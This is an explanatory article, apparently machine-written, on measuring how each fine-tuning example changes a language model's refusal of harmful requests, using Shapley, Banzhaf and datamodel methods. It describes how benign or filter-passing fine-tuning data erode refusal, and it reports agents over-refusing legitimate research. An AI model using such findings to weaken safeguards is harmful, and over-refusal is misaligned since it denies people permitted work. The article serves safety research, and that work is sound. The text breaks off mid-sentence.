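# Measuring how much each fine-tuning example adds to or subtracts from a model's refusal behavior

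## What does it mean for one training example to have a safety value?

A training example's safety value is an estimate of how much it adds to or subtracts from a large language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The value is positive if the example adds refusals and negative if it subtracts them. Companies that release chat models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. Developers often train these models further on their own examples to suit a particular job. This further training, called fine-tuning, can change how often a model refuses even when nobody intended that. Safety values come from data valuation, a family of methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a change in a model's behavior.

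### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the response the developer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) until those responses become more probable. Formally, training looks for the weight change Δθ that makes this sum small:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, sᵢ for the standing instructions in example i, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the desired response. The sum has no term for refusal, so if fine-tuning on cooking questions changes how the model responds to a request for malware, that change is a side effect.

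Side effects of this kind turned out to be large. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar collection, did somewhat less damage. Ten explicitly harmful examples did far more, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

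Later work confirms the effect on newer models and shows how much it depends on the training method. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised its ASR from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, the ASR after 100 examples was 2.4%. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses of safety after LoRA training on school math problems, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take sound as input.

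The change can also go the other way. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge flagged 27% of a small Qwen model's replies to harmful prompts before LoRA training on mathematics problems, and 8.5% afterward. So we can't assume the sign of an example's safety value just because the example is ordinary.

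### Value as a counterfactual

The refusal utility v(S) of a set S of fine-tuning examples is the refusal score of the model after fine-tuning on S. A higher score means that the model refuses more harmful requests. The utility of the empty set, v(∅), is the score of the aligned model before any fine-tuning. If the score is one minus the ASR, the full fine-tuning run by Guo and colleagues has v(∅) = 0.938 and v(S) = 0.246, so the 100 examples together lowered the score by 0.692.

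A safety value is a claim about how that loss breaks down, and the claim is counterfactual: what would refusal have been if one example had been absent? The most direct version is the leave-one-out effect. For an example i in a full training set N, it is

v(N) − v(N without i)

The leave-one-out effect of an example is the model's refusal rate after training on all the data minus its refusal rate after training without that example. A positive effect means that the model refuses more with the example than without it. Dividing the loss of 0.692 equally among the 100 examples gives an average of about −0.007 each, or 0.7 percentage points of attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly two answers on a benchmark of 330 prompts. The leave-one-out effects of the 100 examples may not add up to the total, and fine-tuning is noisy enough that two runs on identical data can differ by more than two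 answers.

The definition doesn't specify which other examples are in the dataset when this one is left out. Qi and colleagues mixed refusal examples (harmful questions with refusing answers) into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first 250 lowered the harmfulness rate by 10 points, the next 250 lowered it by about 2, and a further 500 raised it by about 2, which may be noise. On those figures, a refusal example reduces harmfulness much more in a dataset that has none than in one that already has 500, where it has almost no effect. Leave-one-out measures an example's value only when all the others are present. A Shapley value averages an example's effect over all the orders in which the dataset could have been assembled. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts refusal from which examples were in the training set.

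An example's safety value also depends on the model and the training recipe. In the LoRA run above, training on 100 Alpaca examples raised refusal utility from 0.938 to 0.976, so their average value was slightly positive, whereas under the other recipe it was clearly negative. The small gain is unreliable because the figures come from only two random seeds, but the gap between the two recipes is much too large to ignore. A safety value for an Alpaca example therefore means little unless the training recipe is reported with it.

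Retraining without each example in turn is slow, so many attribution methods instead score training examples against a target set, a small collection of harmful or refusing responses that represents the behavior of interest. Guo and colleagues, following an earlier method, computed the direction in which training on each Alpaca example would push the weights and compared it with the direction for a set of openly harmful examples. Resemblance to a harmful target set should predict a negative safety value, and resemblance to a set of refusals should predict a positive one. These scores are predictions of v that only retraining can check.

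### Content and effect

An example's safety value depends on how the model responds to other prompts after training on that example. This differs from what content filters check, which is whether the text of the question or answer looks harmful.

How harmful an example looks does not always match its effect on refusal. A filter that reads only questions would discard an example in which the model refuses a harmful request, even though that example may strengthen refusal. Harmless-looking examples can also weaken it. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained no toxic vocabulary and that neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor their own GPT-4 judge flagged. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them for ten epochs raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that data in which an automatic filter flagged nothing weakened refusal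 in three models, whereas ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca changed little. Content is still evidence about effect, and openly harmful answers are strong evidence, but passing a filter does not mean that an example's safety value is zero.

### The value depends on how one measures refusal

So far we have taken v as given, but it depends on which replies we count as refusals. That choice can change the size of a safety value and occasionally its sign.

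Keyword matching is the cheapest method. A program looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without one as an answer. Qi and colleagues ran a list of about fifty such phrases and their GPT-4 judge over the same outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Fine-tuning data | Counted as harmful by keywords | Given the worst score by the GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (before Alpaca) | 11.2% | 5.5% |
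| Alpaca, 1 pass | 44.6% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca, 5 passes | 37.3% | 23.0% |
| 10 harmful examples | 77.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 harmful examples | 80.0% | 87.0% |

One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca lowers measured safety by 33 points under keyword matching and by 26 under the judge. Increasing the number of harmful examples from ten to fifty makes the model look less safe under keyword matching but slightly safer under the judge. These last differences are small, but the safety value of a single example is smaller still. Some of the disagreement comes from keyword-matching errors. Asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, one model wrote an article explaining that the evidence shows no link, and keyword matching counted this as compliance. Another reply gave smugglers real help, but keyword matching counted it as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal".

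A judge model reads the request and the reply together and avoids most such mistakes. Its remaining errors tend to be safe replies marked unsafe. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five disagreements were replies that the judge marked compliant and the humans marked safe. *SARSteer* (2025) reports 90.8% agreement on 500 replies, with 43 safe replies marked unsafe and three unsafe replies marked safe.

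A constant bias would cancel, because a safety value is a difference, but this bias depends on the style of the reply. The judge in *SARSteer* reacted to dangerous-sounding topics in replies whose content was safe. An example that taught a model to discuss a dangerous topic without revealing anything harmful could therefore wrongly receive a negative safety value.

Judges also differ in what they measure. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same Alpaca-trained models with one judge for compliance and another for harmfulness. Compliance scores were generally higher, since a model can engage with a bad request without saying anything harmful. In the smallest model, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training. Scores also depend on the prompts. After training on mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored as safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and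 less safe on another.

### Scoring the opening words

A third approach measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with a typical refusal, without generating the reply. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) score each prompt by log p("I can't"), the log probability that the reply opens with those words. They checked this proxy against Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's full replies to 11,000 prompts, which a judge model and human reviewers had labeled as refusals or not. About 88% of the refusals opened with "I can't". The proxy's AUROC is 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one 76.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

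That signal is usable but rather weak, since it puts nearly one pair in four in the wrong order. The missing 12% also matters, because an example that teaches the model to decline in other words may lower the probability of "I can't" without weakening refusal. Habibi and colleagues added "I can't provide this." to the start of the refusals in their own training examples, which makes the data fit the measure but also favors examples that teach the exact phrase. Fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals, so checking the proxy before training doesn't show whether it still works afterwards.

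Researchers accept these weaknesses because a continuous measure is much easier to attribute to individual examples. Suppose that dropping one example raises the probability of a refusal from 0.80 to 0.81 on every one of 330 prompts, and that the model always gives its most likely reply. The model refuses all 330 prompts with or without the example, so the example's value is zero if measured by the count of refusals. The average log-probability of refusal rises by about 0.012 when the example is dropped, so that measure correctly gives the example a small negative value. On a prompt where refusing and complying are almost equally likely, the same small change in probability would change the reply and make the example look important under the count. Gradient-based methods especially need a smooth measure, because the gradient of a yes-or-no count is zero almost everywhere.

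Some evidence supports the gain in precision, though it comes from tests of ability, not refusal. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced scores such as accuracy with a continuous measure based on the probability of the correct answer. On 90% of the benchmarks, this change made small models better predictors of which of two larger models would do better.

A continuous measure can change even when the model's behavior barely does. If the probability of refusing one prompt goes from one in a billion to one in ten million, the average over 330 prompts rises by about 0.014, slightly more than in the example above, but no user would notice. The margin that Guo and colleagues use, the score of the strongest refusing token minus that of the strongest complying one, at least has a meaningful zero, because its sign shows which of the two scores higher. It makes sense to compute values with a continuous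 measure and then confirm the largest ones on full replies.

### Refusing everything, and making no sense

A model that refuses every request would have the highest refusal utility, because v does not account for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 refusals of supposedly harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. On a test with 100 prompts of each kind, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 74 to 97. Overall accuracy fell, and judging from their precision figures, refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 4 to about 38. Some of the training examples suggest why. One is a refusal to explain why a person might not speak English, and such an example could easily get a positive safety value.

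The problem already affects AI agents. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on biology tasks, and many refused legitimate research at least as often as tasks that concealed a hazard. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for over-refusal from v, but then someone must decide how many refused harmless requests offset one refused harmful request. Keeping a separate score for over-refusal avoids hiding that decision in a single number.

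Incoherent output is harder to spot. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and some of the models then answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe, even though answering "C" to a request for malware provides no help. The larger of two Qwen models had a measured harmfulness rate of 6.8% before training and 35.8% in the version with the best science accuracy. Keyword matching would also misclassify these replies, because a single letter contains no apology.

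A model can also look safer because it has lost ability. Qi and colleagues suspected that harmfulness fell after several passes over Alpaca partly because the overtrained model had become worse at giving harmful answers. The same doubt applies to some of the most dramatic figures. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 Alpaca examples, ASR was 71.2%, but the score on MMLU, a broad four-option knowledge test, had dropped from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to guessing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a separate language model finds the text, next to every safety score. For safety values, the check has to cover each retrained model, because an example that only teaches a model to answer in single letters would otherwise be recorded as teaching it to comply.

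## How would a Shapley value divide a change in refusal among the examples?

A Shapley value gives each training example a share of the total change in refusal, v(N) − v(∅). If we add the examples to an empty dataset one at a time, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original aligned model after each addition, the marginal effect of example i in that order is the change in refusal utility when it is added. The Shapley value of i, φᵢ, is the average of its marginal effects over every possible order. These orders are independent of the sequence in which a model sees its examples during training, because each dataset gets its own complete fine-tuning run.

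Many orders put the same examples ahead of i. Grouping those orders together gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of examples that does not contain i, including the empty set. The full dataset has n examples, and S has |S| of them. The right-hand bracket is the marginal effect of i, which is refusal utility after training on S and i minus refusal utility after training on S alone. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of orders of the full dataset in which exactly the examples in S come before i. There are n! orders (n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1), |S|! ways to arrange the examples before i, and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones after it.

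### A worked example

Take an invented dataset of three examples. A and B are harmless answers that nearly duplicate each other, and C demonstrates a refusal. Suppose that fine-tuning on each possible subset gives these refusal rates on a set of harmful prompts:

| Fine-tuning set | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| A | 60% |
| B | 60% |
| A and B | 55% |
| C | 95% |
| A and C | 85% |
| B and C | 85% |
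| A, B and C | 80% |

Three examples have six possible orders. In the order A, B, C, refusal goes from 90 to 60 when A joins, then to 55 with B and up to 80 with C, so the marginal effects are −30, −5 and +25. The other orders work the same way:

| Order of joining | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −30 | −5 | +25 |
| A, C, B | −30 | −5 | +25 |
| B, A, C | −5 | −30 | +25 |
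| B, C, A | −5 | −30 | +25 |
| C, A, B | −10 | −5 | +5 |
| C, B, A | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| Shapley value (average) | −14.2 | −14.2 | +18.3 |
| Leave-one-out effect | −5 | −5 | +25 |

In each order, the effects add up to −10, the total change from 90 to 80, so the Shapley values also add up to −10 (apart from rounding). The leave-one-out effects add up to +15, so anyone who summed them would wrongly conclude that this dataset had strengthened refusal.

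This is largely because A and B are redundant. Removing either one from the full dataset raises refusal by only 5 points, because the other remains and has most of the same effect. Removing both raises refusal by 15 points, from 80 to 95, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. C also hides some of their effect. Without C in the dataset, either harmless answer alone lowers refusal by 30 points, but the leave-one-out calculation doesn't include that drop.

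### From gloves to training data

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which v(S) is the amount a group S of players can win together. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". One of the paper's examples has the same structure as the duplicates above. Each trader owns one glove, and a matching pair sells for a dollar. With two right gloves and one left glove, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and each owner of a right glove gets about 17 cents. Leave-one-out would give both right-glove owners nothing, because either could leave without reducing the group's earnings.

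Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the idea to machine learning under the name Data Shapley, with training examples as the players and the trained model's score as the winnings. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) proposed the same use in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Ghorbani and Zou tested it by planting wrong labels in the training data of three small classifiers, one of them a spam filter with 600 of its 3,000 labels flipped. Checking examples from the lowest Shapley value upward found the wrong labels sooner than checking by leave-one-out, which did about as badly as random checking on two of the three models. This is decent evidence that the averaging picks up something useful, but a researcher could retrain these models very many times, and the utility was accuracy rather than refusal.

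### Which of the axioms suit refusal?

Shapley argued for his formula on the grounds that no other formula satisfies a short list of axioms. Papers on data valuation usually list four axioms. The original list, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, has three because its version of the efficiency axiom also covers players who contribute nothing.

The null player axiom gives a value of zero to any example that never changes refusal, whatever other examples are in the dataset. This is clearly desirable, even if the example's wording is alarming.

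Symmetry requires that two examples with the same effect in every dataset get equal values, so A and B both get −14.2. Without it, a method could favor one because of its position in the file or how its text looks.

Under the additivity axiom, when a score is the sum of several scores, an example's value for the total is the sum of its values for the parts. A refusal rate over 330 prompts is the average of 330 separate results, so an example's value is the average of its values on the individual prompts. A developer can then see whether an example mainly weakens refusals about fraud or about malware. Similarly, if the utility is the refusal rate minus λ times the over-refusal rate, each example's value is its refusal value minus λ times its over-refusal value, so the developer can compute both and choose λ afterwards. A pass-or-fail utility such as "refuses at least 95% of the prompts" can't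 be split up this way, because it is not a sum or average of the results on individual prompts.

Efficiency, the requirement that the values sum to v(N) − v(∅), is closer to a convention. It is essential for dividing up a loss but unnecessary for finding the worst examples. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) points out that multiplying every value by the same positive number breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. Even the division can be hard to interpret when some examples raise refusal and others lower it. For instance, A's value of −14.2 is 142% of the total fall. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) calls efficiency a natural requirement for fair division, but not for describing a player's prospects in a given role, which is the paper's interest. Looking for risky training examples seems closer to that second purpose.

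Ghorbani and Zou left efficiency out of their list of properties and stated that the other three determine the formula up to a constant. This is wrong, because leave-one-out also has those three properties. Without efficiency, a family of methods satisfies them.

### The Banzhaf value and other semivalues

Members of this family are called semivalues. They all average the same marginal effects, but with different weights. The analysis by Dubey and colleagues leads to a convenient way to picture them. Pick a probability t, let each of the other examples enter the dataset independently with probability t, and record the effect of adding example i. Leave-one-out sets t to 1, so that everything else is always present. The Shapley value draws t evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1. The Banzhaf value fixes t at one half, which makes every subset of the other examples equally likely:

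βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ_S [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In the worked example, adding A changes refusal by −30 on its own, −5 with B present, −10 with C present and −5 with both, so its Banzhaf value is −12.5. B's value is also −12.5, and C's is +20. The three values sum to −5, which shows that the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) recommends it for training data because its rankings tolerate more noise in the worst case than those of any other semivalue.

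That tolerance has a drawback when a dataset contains many near-copies. Suppose ten examples are identical, the first to join lowers refusal by 30 points, and the other nine then add nothing. Each one joins first in a tenth of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of −3. The Banzhaf value averages over all 512 subsets of the other nine, and an example changes refusal only when it joins the empty subset, so each gets about −0.06. Leave-one-out gives each of them zero. Collections such as Alpaca contain many similar harmless answers, so Banzhaf values could attribute almost none of the drop in refusal to a large group of examples that together cause much of it.

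Shapley values give credit to redundant examples but don't show which examples are redundant. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes three data owners in two situations. In the first, each owner holds a different third of the data that a model needs. In the second, two owners hold the same two-thirds and the third owner holds the rest. Every owner's Shapley value is one-third in both situations, so a buyer can't use the values to decide which pair of owners to choose. The leave-one-out effect is one-third for every owner in the first situation, but zero for the two owners with the same data in the second. Reporting both numbers for each fine-tuning example would therefore be more informative than reporting only one, and a large gap between them would be a sign that the example's effect depends heavily on the other examples.

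### Should tiny training sets count for so much?

The Shapley value gives every dataset size the same total weight. With 5,000 examples, the empty set counts for as much as all the sets of 2,500 examples put together. Small sets tend to have the most influence on an example's value, because adding one example usually matters most when there are few others. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) analyzes utilities that depend smoothly on the mix of data in a set. For these, the effect of adding an example to a set of size k shrinks roughly as 1/k. If that held exactly for a dataset of 5,000 and we left aside the empty set, sets of up to 100 examples would supply about 57% of an example's Shapley value, and sets with at least half the data would supply about 8%.

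The loss of refusal may be concentrated even more in the earliest examples. In the full fine-tuning runs by Guo and colleagues, refusal utility was lower after 100 Alpaca examples (0.246) than after 5,000 (0.288). If 100 random examples typically lower it that much, the first 100 positions in an order account for more than the entire loss. Each example would then get its share of the loss mainly from the 2% of orders in which it is among the first 100 to join.

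Whether this is a defect depends on what the developer wants to know. Someone who wants to drop 100 examples out of 5,000 will next train on the remaining 4,900, and an example's effect in a dataset of twelve is a poor guide to that run, so it makes more sense to concentrate the weight on large sets. But if almost any hundred examples are enough to make the model stop refusing, every effect measured near the full dataset will be close to zero. The developer would learn only that no single example matters, and would need the small sets to trace the loss of refusal to the examples.

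Small sets also have a statistical advantage. Kwon and Zou gave wrong labels to 10% of the examples in several datasets of 200. In small training sets, the marginal effects of the mislabeled examples differed clearly from those of the correctly labeled ones. In sets of more than 150 examples, the two groups' effects overlapped in every dataset they show. Their method, Beta Shapley, lets the analyst give more weight to small or large sets, and they favor small ones. So an example's effect is hardest to measure in the large sets that best match a real fine-tuning run.

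The formula does not specify how long to train on small sets. One pass over ten examples may barely change the model. Training for as many steps as the full run would repeat each example hundreds of times, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten passes over ten harmless-looking examples to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Training for a single pass and training for a fixed number of steps could give very different values of v(S) for small S, and therefore very different Shapley values, so a study would have to report which rule it used.

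All these averages describe a training recipe applied to many datasets, most of which nobody would use in practice. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that Shapley values based on retraining are the same for every model the recipe produces. A company that wants to know why one particular model stopped refusing is asking a somewhat different question. For that purpose, the paper proposes In-Run Data Shapley, which attributes the behavior of the model from a single run to its training examples.

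### Estimating the values from random orders

Exact calculation requires v(S) for every subset, which is more than a million fine-tuning runs for just 20 examples. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample orders at random. For each order, they start from v(∅), add the examples one by one, retrain after each addition and record the change in v. An example's estimated value is the average change in v from adding it, taken over the sampled orders.

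If the first order drawn in the worked example is A, B, C, the estimates are −30 for A, −5 for B and +25 for C. If the next is C, B, A, the averages become −17.5 for A, −7.5 for B and +15 for C. The estimates sum to −10 after each order, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values are accurate. After two orders, A still looks more than twice as harmful as its near-duplicate B. The estimates are unbiased and vary less as the number of orders grows, but each complete order requires about as many fine-tuning runs as there are examples.

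To save training runs, Ghorbani and Zou stop retraining partway through each order, once the score of the growing dataset comes within a chosen tolerance of v(N), and record a marginal effect of zero for the remaining examples. They base the tolerance on how much the score varies across resamples of the test set. This is reasonable for accuracy, which usually climbs and then levels off as data accumulate.

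The assumption can fail for refusal because the aligned model starts with a high score, which some examples may lower and others raise. In the worked example, v(∅) is 90 and v(N) is 80. With a tolerance of more than 10 points, the algorithm would stop before adding anything and give all three examples a value of zero. The same would happen with any dataset in which the refusal demonstrations roughly cancel the damage from the other examples, however large the separate effects were. One fix would be to allow truncation only after the dataset reaches a minimum size. Truncation would still skip the effects of adding examples to nearly complete datasets, which are the most relevant for deciding what to drop.

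### What researchers have valued so far

No published study seems to have computed Shapley values for individual fine-tuning examples with refusal or harmfulness as the utility. The closest studies use players other than individual examples, score a different behavior, or don't train the model.

The closest technical match is probably *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), which values individual fine-tuning examples for language models. It used BERT, a small older model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews and recognize paraphrases, and Llama-2-7B to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It computed the values with FreeShap, an approximation that avoids repeated fine-tuning. To its authors' knowledge, the experiments matched the largest scale in research on making Data Shapley efficient. The formula would also allow a similar study of refusal,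 but identifying a refusal requires judging free text, whereas a classification task has one correct label per input.

In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) study alignment training, which is closer to the subject here. They define v(∅) as the base model's score, as one would for refusal. However, their players are whole datasets of human preferences, and their utility comes from reward models, which are trained to rate replies. The datasets' values changed depending on which reward model was used. They train one model per dataset and reconstruct the combinations by assuming that the datasets' effects on the log probabilities of replies add up. It would be risky to apply that assumption to single examples without testing it, because with near-duplicates like A and B, the second may add little once the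 model has trained on the first.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) value individual records without fine-tuning a model. One of their two datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, includes conversations about harmlessness. They place one record in the prompt as a demonstration and measure how much this changes the probability of the recorded response to a similar prompt. This amounts to v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of an example when no others are present. On 200 targets from the other dataset, which contains rated answers, they compared this shortcut with Shapley values estimated from 20 random orders of 15 demonstrations. The average rank correlation was 0.66, not far below the 0.73 between estimates from two halves of the sampled orders.

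Their shortcut works well enough for its purpose, finding annotation mistakes. Applied to refusal, it would undervalue refusal demonstrations, even if real fine-tuning replaced the prompt demonstrations. In the worked example, it would give −30 to A, −30 to B and only +5 to C. An aligned model already refuses most harmful requests, so a refusal demonstration can add little until other examples have weakened refusal.

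## How would a datamodel learn each example's effect from many training runs?

When researchers estimate Shapley values from random orders, each fine-tuning run contributes to the estimates for only two examples, the one that has just joined the dataset and the one that joins next. A datamodel, which predicts refusal utility from the list of examples in the training set, uses every run to estimate the effects of all the examples at once. Its usual linear form is

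v̂(S) = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ, summing over the examples i in S

Here v̂(S) is the predicted refusal utility, and θ₀ is a constant. Each θᵢ is the fixed amount that example i adds whenever it is in S, and it serves as that example's safety value.

### Fitting the coefficients

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed the method for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Choose a fraction α and draw m random subsets of the training data, each holding that fraction of the n examples.
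2. Train a new model on each subset and record the behavior of interest, yₖ for subset k.
3. Write each subset as a row of n zeros and ones, with zₖᵢ = 1 if example i was present.
4. Find the coefficients that minimize (1/m) Σₖ (θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢzₖᵢ − yₖ)² + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|.

This is ordinary regression with one predictor per training example, which records only whether the example was in the training set, not its text. Because the subsets are random, one example's presence is almost unrelated to any other's. Without the last term, an example's coefficient is therefore close to the average behavior in the runs that included it minus the average behavior in the runs that left it out.

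The last term, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every nonzero coefficient, so examples with weak evidence of an effect get a coefficient of exactly zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty and is chosen using a separate set of trained models. Ilyas and colleagues had 50,000 coefficients to estimate for each test image, and without a penalty the regression fitted noise. Its error on new subsets was higher with 300,000 training runs and no penalty than with 10,000 runs and the best penalty.

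The penalty suits behavior that depends on a few training examples, as a model's output on one photograph plausibly does. It may suit refusal less well, because if thousands of harmless examples each lower refusal slightly, the penalty could set most of their coefficients to zero even though together they cause the whole drop in refusal.

### How well it worked on images

In the 300,000 runs, Ilyas and colleagues trained small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained another 150,000 on halves of a satellite image collection. For networks trained on new random halves of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the datamodels' predictions and the networks' actual outputs was above 0.99.

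The actual outputs used for that correlation were averages over 100 networks trained on the same subset, which removes most of the training noise. The correlation also pools many test images, so it partly reflects differences between images, some of which are easy whatever the training set. In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen photographs from the full training set, although they had fitted the datamodels only to random halves. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98, again pooled over images. They say they have very little justification for why a linear function should work this well.

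### Refusal as the outcome

For refusal, yₖ would come from giving harmful prompts to the model fine-tuned on subset k. Ilyas and colleagues chose a continuous outcome, partly because least squares works poorly with yes-or-no results. They used a margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. The refusal margin that Guo and colleagues use is the natural equivalent for refusal.

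Fitting a separate datamodel for each of the 330 harmful prompts takes no more training runs than fitting one for their average, because the same fine-tuned models can answer every prompt. As with Shapley values, averaging the separate datamodels' coefficients gives the coefficients for the average if there is no penalty, but a developer can't recover the separate coefficients from the average. An example that raises refusal of fraud requests by 10 points and lowers refusal of malware requests by 10 points would get a value of zero on a test with equal numbers of each.

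The one advantage of fitting to the average is that it is less noisy, so the fit may detect an example that lowers refusal very slightly on every prompt, even if that example falls below the penalty's threshold in all 330 separate fits. Averaging reduces the noise less than it would with 330 independent measurements, because all the outputs of one training run share its random errors (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*). Doing both kinds of fit takes almost no extra compute once the models are trained.

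### The worked example as a regression

The invented dataset of A, B and C has only eight subsets, so we can fit a linear datamodel to all of them, with equal weight and no penalty. Refusal averages 70% over the four subsets with A and 82.5% over the four without it, so A's coefficient is −12.5 percentage points. B's is the same. Refusal averages 86.25% with C and 66.25% without it, so C's coefficient is +20 points.

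These are the Banzhaf values. In general, the best linear fit to all subsets, weighted equally, has the Banzhaf values as its coefficients, a result that *Explaining by Removing* (2020) credits to Hammer and Holzman (1992). *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) proves the same result for training data when each example enters a subset with probability one half. The fit's constant is the average outcome minus half the sum of the coefficients, here 76.25 − (−2.5) = 78.75.

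| Fine-tuning set | Actual refusal rate | Linear prediction | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 78.75% | +11.25 |
| A | 60% | 66.25% | −6.25 |
| B | 60% | 66.25% | −6.25 |
| A and B | 55% | 53.75% | +1.25 |
| C | 95% | 98.75% | −3.75 |
| A and C | 85% | 86.25% | −1.25 |
| B and C | 85% | 86.25% | −1.25 |
| A, B and C | 80% | 73.75% | +6.25 |

This fit accounts for 84% of the variance in refusal, which is good by the usual measure. But its predictions are off by more than 11 points for the model before fine-tuning and by more than 6 points for the full dataset, the two cases a developer knows best. It implies that the dataset lowers refusal by 5 points, but refusal actually falls by 10. No three coefficients could fit all eight rates, because A's coefficient has to be the same whether or not B is present.

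A penalty would also move the coefficients away from the Banzhaf values. With λ = 5, each shrinks toward zero by 10 points, to −2.5, −2.5 and +10.

The link to Banzhaf values holds up reasonably well on a real model. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify news articles. They used every combination of eight groups of training data, so they could calculate the exact Banzhaf and Shapley values. Linear datamodels fitted to 128 of the 256 combinations estimated the Banzhaf values with a median relative error of 17% and the Shapley values with a median relative error of 36%.

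### The choice of fraction

Changing the fraction of data in each subset changes what the coefficients measure. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) extends the result to other inclusion probabilities. Each coefficient is then the example's average effect when every other example is present with that probability. In the worked example:

| Chance of including each example | A and B, each | C |
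|---|---|---|
| 10% | −25.7 | +8.8 |
| 50% | −12.5 | +20.0 |
| 90% | −5.7 | +24.8 |

At 90%, the coefficients are close to the leave-one-out effects of −5 and +25. At 10%, they are close to the effect each example has on its own.

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the choice of subset size with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the training subsets are large, nearly all of them contain plenty of similar planes, so the network always classifies the photograph correctly and no single training image seems to matter. Smaller subsets sometimes contain none of these planes, so the regression can divide their combined effect among the individual images. When a prediction depends on a few unusual images, large subsets work better.

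Harmless fine-tuning examples look more like the planes. If 100 Alpaca examples do about as much damage as 5,000, as in the full fine-tuning runs by Guo and colleagues, random halves of the dataset would all do about the same damage, and the regression would have little variation to fit. The subsets would have to hold well under 100 examples, or less than 2% of the data. Each example would then appear in fewer than one run in fifty, so the regression would need many more runs. Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million networks on 10% subsets, five times as many as on halves, so each image appeared in the same number of runs.

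### Subsets of one size leave the sign open

Drawing every subset at the same size, as in the original method, creates a further problem for safety values. Suppose that we had trained only on the three pairs from the worked example, with refusal rates of 55% for A and B, 85% for A and C, and 85% for B and C. Each of these datamodels fits all three rates perfectly:

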